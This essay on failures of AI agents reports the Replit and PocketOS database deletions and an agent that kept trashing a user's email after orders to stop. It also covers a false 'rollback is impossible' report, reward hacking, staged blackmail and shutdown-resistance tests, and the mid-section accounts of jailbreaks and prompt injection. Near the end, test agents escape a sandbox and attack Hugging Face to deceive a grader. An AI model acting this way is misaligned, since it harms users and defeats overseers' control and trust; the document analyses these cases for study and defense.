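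Suppose, using invented amounts, that answering a question takes €1 worth of the user's time. If bad advice costs €2, the agent should guess only when it is more than 50% confident. Before paying for a non-refundable room at €146, it should be more than 99% sure, and before risking a database worth €100,000, it should be 99.999% sure. The rule works only if the agent notices that there is something to ask about.

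### Misreading, guessing and forgetting

Sometimes the agent misreads what the request does contain. People who report a bug in a program often add their own theory of the cause, and according to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), agents frequently follow the theory even when it is wrong. The user offered the theory as a hint, but the agent treats it as fact. The benchmark tests whether an agent will trust its own observations over plausible but mistaken explanations included in its tasks.

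In other cases the agent fills a gap with a guess. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes agents that had to cancel a record when two records matched the request. In one set of runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned the other match 63% of the time, too late for the user to choose between them.

An agent can also lose an instruction it was given. This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer and took instructions by chat message. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). She then gave it her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", as Willison quotes her.

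The agent started putting Yue's mail in the trash. One command targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and sent two more orders to stop over the next two minutes. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. Email services usually keep the trash for a while, so she may have been able to get them back.

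Yue blamed *compaction*. When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the scaffold replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out an order to wait, the model chooses its next action as though nobody had given that order. This would explain why the small inbox had caused no trouble, but not why the agent also ignored three new orders to stop. Another user suggested that other instructions had encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. Yue replied that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

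### Tests with incomplete instructions

Researchers can't test agents on real inboxes to find out how often this happens. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues built ToolEmu, an early systematic test of agents with underspecified instructions. It uses simulated tools. When the agent calls one, a second language model writes what the tool might have returned, such as a receipt for a bank transfer, and the agent continues from there. Dangerous actions therefore harm nobody, and researchers don't need to build a working banking system to test how an agent uses one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AM-Bench* that ToolEmu's scoring also takes into account whether the agent asks for clarification. However, the second model can invent a response no real bank would give, so people have to check whether the failures could happen with real tools.

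*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 69 tasks for coding agents, such as deleting an outdated branch or undoing a release. The researchers based the tasks on documented accidents and the known behaviour of software tools, and used real programs where they could and close imitations elsewhere. Each task had one safe solution. They changed only the wording of the request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether the operation affected an isolated system or a shared one. This gave 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 in all.

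The agents could act without approval, and a program compared the environment before and after each run. An agent *overstepped* if it changed something other than the target or took a broader action than necessary. The table gives percentages of all runs. In the remaining runs, the agents mostly stopped without acting or asking.

| Scaffold and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked the user |
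|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

Every agent tested overstepped more often than it did the job safely. In the runs where they acted, the agents overstepped between 55.8% and 67.8% of the time. But these figures are a poor guide to how often an agent does damage at work, because they depend on how many vague requests the researchers chose to include, and most of the models were small.

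When the request identified its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe. That share fell to 8.6% with the vaguest descriptions of the target, such as "the old one" when several things were old. Vagueness about the action itself did less harm, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%.

The possible damage barely affected how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request concerned an isolated system and 64.0% when it concerned a shared one. L in the rule above was much larger for the shared system, so an agent that took it into account would have acted less often. The researchers signalled this difference only through the wording, with two levels instead of four, so it may have been easier to miss. Still, none of the five agents became much more cautious when the system was shared.

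Huang and colleagues instead removed one part of the request at a time. They ran 48 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four scaffolds. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average on the complete request. The figures are percentages of runs.

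| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if users had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | n/a |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the instruction left out the goal or necessary context, the agents usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. When it left out the restrictions, they finished as often as usual but almost always broke a rule on the way. A user who saw only the finished job would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Nobody had told the agents the rules, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience. The researchers had supplied tools that could reach protected information or do more than the task required, which probably made violations more common than in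 ordinary work.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people program by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also had a file of standing instructions not to change anything without explicit permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. But it deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

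Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but this freeze existed only as text, and SaaStr found that Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. Lemkin had also assumed that the preview and live versions of the app used separate databases, but they shared one. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and he got the data back.

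In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes a deletion that nobody had asked for or thought to forbid explicitly. His company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it found a credential that didn't match, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

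To do this, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. It erased the live database, which was stored on the volume, and the backups that PocketOS could see.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane announcing the recovery on 27 April. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got everything back.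 The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the option wasn't obvious to someone creating a token, and the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

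Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He called this a confession. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty. Press reports repeated both statements, sometimes as though they explained what had happened.

These explanations are generated text, like everything else a model writes. By the time the user asks for one, the context contains the rules, the commands, the damage and an angry question. The model is then likely to list the rules it broke and admit guilt, whatever caused the deletion. It has no separate record of its reasons. Programmers who discussed the case on Hacker News made much the same objection to the word "confession".

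Parts of such a message can still be true. A reader can check the commands it mentions against the logs, but no log entry can confirm that an agent panicked. Replit's agent made its false statement about the rollback just as confidently, and Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had relied on it. Reasoning that a model wrote *before* it acted is somewhat better evidence, because it was in the context when the model chose the action. But an agent can still write one thing and do another, as a ReAct agent did.

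### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is for agents to ask more questions. Auto-GPT had no command for this, and how often an agent asks still depends on its scaffold. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking questions.

Questions take up the user's time, and an agent that stops to ask at midnight may do nothing until morning. Some models already ask unnecessary questions. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of clear instructions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%. Both still acted at their usual rate when a tool returned only part of the records, even though a question would have helped then.

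Agents also can't ask about a gap they haven't noticed. If a request could refer to any of four branches, the agent can see all four and ask which one the user means, but it may see nothing to suggest that a restriction is missing. This probably explains why Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would add 24 percentage points to the success rate when the goal is missing and only about three when the restrictions are. Even these estimates assume that the user's reply supplies everything the request lacked. Huang and colleagues advise users to state restrictions before anything else, but someone has to think of the restrictions first, as with Weld and Etzioni's constraints.

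Reversible actions help with gaps in an instruction that nobody thought of. An agent can archive a message instead of deleting it, or write a draft instead of sending it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) is about classifying agents' actions by reversibility, which would let a scaffold treat permanent ones differently. Before the PocketOS case, Railway gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume from its dashboard, but its interface for programs deleted volumes immediately. Railway later applied the same delay to both.

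With the delay, a user who wants to free up space has to wait two days, and one who wants personal data gone for good may object to the company keeping it. The delay also only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. PocketOS noticed almost immediately because its customers depended on the data, but a user might not miss an old folder of photographs for months. An agent can also hold an email back for a while, but it can't retrieve one that a stranger has already read.

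Backups cover a longer period, provided the agent can't delete them along with the original. They take up storage, and restoring one loses any changes made since, which for PocketOS would have meant three months of bookings. They also can't recover money already spent. Replit now lets customers return a live database to an earlier point in time, and its *Data recovery* gives seven days of history on one paid plan.

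Of these remedies, only narrow permissions can prevent the action without relying on the model's judgement. If PocketOS's token had allowed only changes to web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion whatever the agent had inferred about staging. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and an agent with permission to read her mail but not delete it could have made them just as well. After Lemkin's case, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development one by default.

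Restricting an agent's access reduces its usefulness most directly. An agent that can only read mail can't clear the inbox, even after the user approves its suggestions, and one confined to the development database can't repair a fault that appears only in the live data. Someone also has to work out in advance what access a task needs, which is hard for the open-ended tasks that people most want to hand over. It is much easier to give the agent a single token with broad access.

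Crane wanted service providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. On Hacker News, several programmers doubted that an ordinary confirmation step would have helped, since the agent could have answered yes. Another programmer described building interfaces that respond to a dangerous request with a list of what it would delete and a code that the caller must send back to proceed. An agent would receive that list as an observation, so one that had wrongly assumed it was deleting a staging volume would have had a chance to read that the volume belonged to the live system. It might still have gone ahead, like the agents that mentioned the second matching record only afterwards.

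## Harmful instructions from users and from strangers

A clarifying question doesn't help when the user wants something harmful, because the agent may already understand the request perfectly and carry it out well. An agent can also end up following instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email it reads.

### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, according to Know Your Meme, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of an Auto-GPT run. The user had given the program goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The program ran in continuous mode, so nobody approved its commands.

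Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes a run of ChaosGPT, an agent given that goal. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons available and read in a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent to help with the research, but the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into helping, failed, and went back to searching alone. When Vice wrote about the run, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

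The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents. None of this brought it closer to a weapon, and its plan included no steps for getting a bomb after reading about one. Auto-GPT also failed at much easier goals that spring. The run therefore shows how little the agents of 2023 could do, and gives no reason to expect a more capable agent to fail the same way.

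The second agent, which refused to help, ran on GPT-3.5, and The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT did too. If so, the same model that planned the destruction of humanity as ChaosGPT declined to help with it as the second agent.

### Harmful questions and harmful tasks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful questions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models also refuse harmful tasks. The researchers wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expanded them to 440 by varying the wording. One task tells the agent to find a passport forger and order a fake passport by email. The tools were simulated, so the agent sent no real emails.

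Each task needed between two and eight tools, and an agent earned partial credit for completing some of the steps. This "harm score" matters because an agent that agrees to commit fraud but fails does less damage than one that succeeds. The researchers also wrote a harmless version of every task, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to measure what each model could do when it had no reason to refuse.

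Many models complied. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the malicious tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. The researchers then added a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's refusal training, which they had adapted from one for chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less competent.

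To compare tasks with questions, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. The percentages below show how often each model refused.

| Model | Tasks | Questions | Tasks, with jailbreak | Questions, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 72.7 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4 | 93.2 | 68.2 | 100 |
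| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 95.5 | 29.5 | 72.7 |

Without the jailbreak, every model refused questions more often than tasks. Some of the gaps were small. The percentages appear to be out of 44 requests, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's seven-point gap would be three requests. The jailbreak made the gap much wider for two of the models but had the opposite effect on Claude 3 Haiku. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that developers had focused their refusal training on chat, and that it sometimes failed to transfer to tasks.

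Simple changes to the prompt helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason before acting, its refusal rate without the jailbreak rose from 48.9% to 61.7%. When they told it to refuse anything malicious or illegal, the rate was 82.6% without the jailbreak and 89.4% with it. But they hadn't adapted the jailbreak to get around this instruction, as an attacker would. Mistral Large 2 still refused nothing with the jailbreak.

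Newer models do better by their developers' own measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra recognises harm in requests to agents more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic's tests covered computer security, where attackers and people doing legitimate work can make the same request.

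### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers can hide their purpose, unlike the users in AgentHarm, who stated it openly. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

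The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of the agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own. A model that refuses every request it recognises as harmful can still do harm this way, because the harmful purpose is clear only from the jobs taken together, and no single instance received them all. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

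Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. At its busiest, the agent made several requests per second.

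The estimate covers only tactical work, not building the software or choosing whom to attack. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and timing of requests and gives no formula for it. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. The agent ran these tools and interpreted their output. Outside confirmation of the details would be useful because Anthropic could see only what passed through its own model, and because it sells that model for defending against such attacks.

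The agent's errors limited the campaign. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This unreliability is weak protection, because it also frustrates legitimate users, and developers are working hard to remove it.

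Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and improved its detection. It argues that companies should keep releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities; its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on defenders adopting the tools as fast as attackers do.

### Instructions in the text an agent reads

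An agent can follow bad instructions even when its user has good intentions. The hotel agent's context contains the user's request, the developer's instructions, and every page it has read. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the policy π(aₜ | cₜ) separates the parts the agent should obey from the parts that are only information.

Scaffolds mark where the user's message ends and a web page begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. Ordinary software can separate instructions from data by design. For example, a properly written booking site stores a guest's review as data and displays it without executing it.

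An agent can't disregard everything it reads, either. If a review mentions that the Cedro is closed for repairs, the agent should change its plan. But it should ignore a sentence on the same page telling AI agents to book the most expensive suite, even though that sentence also bears on which room to book.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of this problem, which they called *indirect prompt injection*. They pointed out that a stranger could plant text wherever a model was likely to retrieve it, such as a public page, an email or a shared code library. They compared reading such text to running a program from an unknown source. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that attackers would be users typing directly into the model to get around its rules.

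Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion software, and on test applications they built with GPT-4. Text on a web page could influence Bing Chat even though the person viewing the page couldn't see it. The possible harms they list include stealing personal data, spreading scams, and distorting summaries. An assistant that both reads and sends email could also pass an attack on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm. They found that an attacker might not need to spell out every step, because a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps for itself.

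### Measuring prompt injection

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, drawn from 27 goals in total, for 629 cases. In the travel environment, for example, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and the attacker wants the agent to reserve the most expensive one in Paris.

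Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code to check what had changed in the environment. They didn't use a language model as simulator and judge, as ToolEmu does, because a planted instruction might take over that model as well as the agent. They recorded how often the agent finished the user's task and how often the attacker got what they wanted.

The best agents followed the attacker in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a separate attack detector lowered the rate to 8%. Attacks rarely succeeded when their goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing someone a security code. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker models often couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction even when they accepted it. Even a failed attack could do damage, since most models' completion rate on users' tasks fell by 10 to 25 percentage points when an attack was present.

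By 2026, developers were publishing attack success rates for their own models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The results give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
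| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-6 Astra came out too late for this comparison. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks its model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one in 480 still succeeded.

These rates depend so much on the test that a single figure for a model means little. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested the same model in a web browser with its additional safeguards off, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, VentureBeat reports. None of 200 attempts succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When that model controlled a graphical interface, also without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat.

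The best result so far is for Opus 5 in a browser, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Some scenarios could still be vulnerable. If 2.3% of all possible scenarios were, a random sample of 129 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Attackers also look for scenarios that work rather than choosing them at random.

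### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker whose email has no effect can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 0.2% per attempt, the formula gives 3% after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. The next table compares the formula with published measurements. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

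| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the difference grows from under 5 percentage points after 10 attempts to about 36 after 100. This is probably because scenarios vary in difficulty, as tasks do in METR's data. Some attacks succeed within a few attempts, while in other scenarios every attempt fails, so extra attempts add few new successes. The lower rates are mildly reassuring, but a 63% success rate after 100 attempts is still high. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than one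 who repeats a fixed set of attempts.

An attacker can target many people's agents with a single page. If a million agents read a page with an attack that works 0.2% of the time, about 2,000 of them will follow the attacker's instructions. Users can't tell from an agent's record of good behaviour whether the next page it reads will contain an attack that works.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find attacks that work on the model, then trains the model to resist them while still finishing its task. In AgentDojo, more capable models were easier to attack, and this kind of training is probably why they no longer are. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks for the test on which Astra scored 99.79%, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with that attacker. Outside tests help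 address this problem. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes, used a large public competition to study indirect injection.

Companies add further safeguards around the trained model. In the browser test of Opus 4.8, these reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. On a different browser test, Anthropic reports that its improved safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

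Defending against these attacks can make a model or safeguard too suspicious. Users often want an agent to act on instructions in a document, for example to install a program by following its manual. An agent that treated every instruction in a file as an attack would fail at this. Training against malicious users made Sonnet 5 refuse more legitimate requests, and training against malicious text carries the same risk. An agent that did nothing would resist every attack, so evaluations should report the rate of completed tasks alongside the rate of resisted attacks, as AgentDojo does.

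Even very good training makes a model likely to resist harmful instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will. Debenedetti and colleagues expected that stopping stronger prompt injection attacks would require major advances in models' ability to distinguish instructions from data. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Limiting what the agent can do

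Developers can instead assume that some attacks will work and design the scaffold to restrict what the agent can do afterwards. One design uses two models. The first plans the actions from the user's request, while the second reads untrusted pages but has no tools. The second model might return only a price and a date, which leaves little room for a malicious instruction.

Another design, information flow control, tracks where each piece of data came from. The scaffold labels the user's request as trusted and every web page as untrusted, along with anything the agent derives from those pages. A fixed rule then blocks certain actions that depend on untrusted data, such as sending a saved card number to an address the agent found on a page. Microsoft's FIDES is a system of this kind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection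 deterministically. This means that, for the actions it covers, the rule applies no matter how persuasive the planted text is or how many times an attacker tries.

Strict defenses also prevent the agent from doing some ordinary tasks alone. In AgentDojo, one such task is to invite a colleague to Slack using the email address on her website, and another is to pay a bill saved in a file. Both require the agent to read a document that someone else may have written and then act on an address or account number in it. A rule strict enough to stop the agent from paying a forged bill would also stop it from paying a genuine one, unless the user steps in to approve it.

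The hotel agent has the same difficulty, because it must read hotels' pages before choosing one, so its payment always depends on untrusted text. The scaffold could fix the €150 limit and the free cancellation requirement before the agent reads anything, and refuse any payment that breaks either. That would prevent the agent from booking the expensive suite, but text on a hotel's page could still lead the agent to choose that hotel over a better one at €140, because the booking would satisfy every rule the user had set.

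## When an agent breaks its limits to finish the task

An agent can also do harm that neither its user nor a stranger asked for. Suppose every page the hotel agent reads is honest, but the booking site keeps rejecting the user's card. The agent could report this and stop. But if it can open the user's files, it might find an employer's card there and use it to get the room, even though nobody told it to.

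### Steps that serve many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals unless their designers prevented it. They wouldn't have to value any of this for its own sake. A robot whose only goal was to win at chess would have a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't win while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that systems with very different final goals would share certain *instrumental subgoals*, intermediate steps that help with almost any goal. For example, money and computer access are useful both for booking hotels and for proving theorems.

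An agent that weighed costs against benefits would take such a step when

Δp × V > c

where Δp is how much the step raises its chance of reaching the goal, V is the value of the goal, and c is the cost of the step. For most errands Δp is close to zero, since an agent can book a room without controlling the booking site. It is larger when the permitted route doesn't work, as with the rejected card. The cost c includes harm to other people only if the agent's training or instructions make that harm count. The theory therefore identifies steps that would be useful to an agent, but it doesn't settle whether a particular agent will take them.

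### How training can reward cheating

Training can produce the same behaviour in a model that never reasons this way. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in attempts that scored above average. Suppose the developers include a task without realising it is impossible. In seven of eight attempts, the agent tries honestly and scores 0. In the eighth it cheats, the grader misses this, and it scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above average and each honest attempt is 0.125 below. If the grader had caught the cheating and given it 0, all eight scores would have been equal, and the model wouldn't have learned to avoid cheating. To discourage cheating, the grader has to score it below an honest failure.

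Researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI gives examples from its own training in its August 2026 technical report on the attack described below. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, which earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but the page it was using had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights over its environment and changed the time, which also earned a reward. The second task gave the model practice in getting around restrictions when the tools it needed were missing, even though the task itself seems harmless.

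OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also points out that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from reward hacks during training.

### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

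The researchers measured these percentages in a scenario they built to leave the agent few other options. Anthropic acknowledged that the prompt put the important facts unusually close together, which may have encouraged the models to use them. A model that was only continuing a story might well choose blackmail even if it had no goal of avoiding replacement. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use.

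Anthropic then sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by whether the model had stated that the scenario was real or that it was a test. The model blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. That counts against the idea that it resorted to blackmail only because it knew the scenario was fictional. But the researchers hadn't assigned these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs could explain part of the difference.

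Summerfield and colleagues (2025), many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticised this kind of research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared the research to early attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for proper control conditions and more caution with words that attribute mental states to models.

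Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether agents would let someone shut them down. The agent had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The agent could prevent this by altering the shutdown program. In results from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Even when instructed to allow the shutdown, it prevented it in 7 of 100.

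Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous, because the agent was supposed to finish the problems but also allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Much of the original result therefore seems to have come from unclear priorities rather than a drive to survive.

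Palisade replied in September 2025 with a larger study of 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Clearer instructions made a large difference there too, but some models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to. A model that training had rewarded for finishing tasks could do this without any wish to survive, by treating a shutdown like any other obstacle.

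### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do, and ran them in sandboxes without internet access.

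The agents could install software from a shared store on OpenAI's internal network. They found they could also use the store to exchange messages and, by exploiting its flaws, to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, this had started two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the store and fails |
| 13 May | Agents find notes that others have left in the store, and it becomes a message board |
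| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store; OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator access, repairs the store and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
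| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects its agents to the intrusion and announces it |

The agents got into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in the company's software and using login credentials that people had left exposed online. They ran their own commands on 41 of its server processes, downloaded four private collections of code, and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

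OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' records on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

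The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive this grader and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. METR had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

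| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
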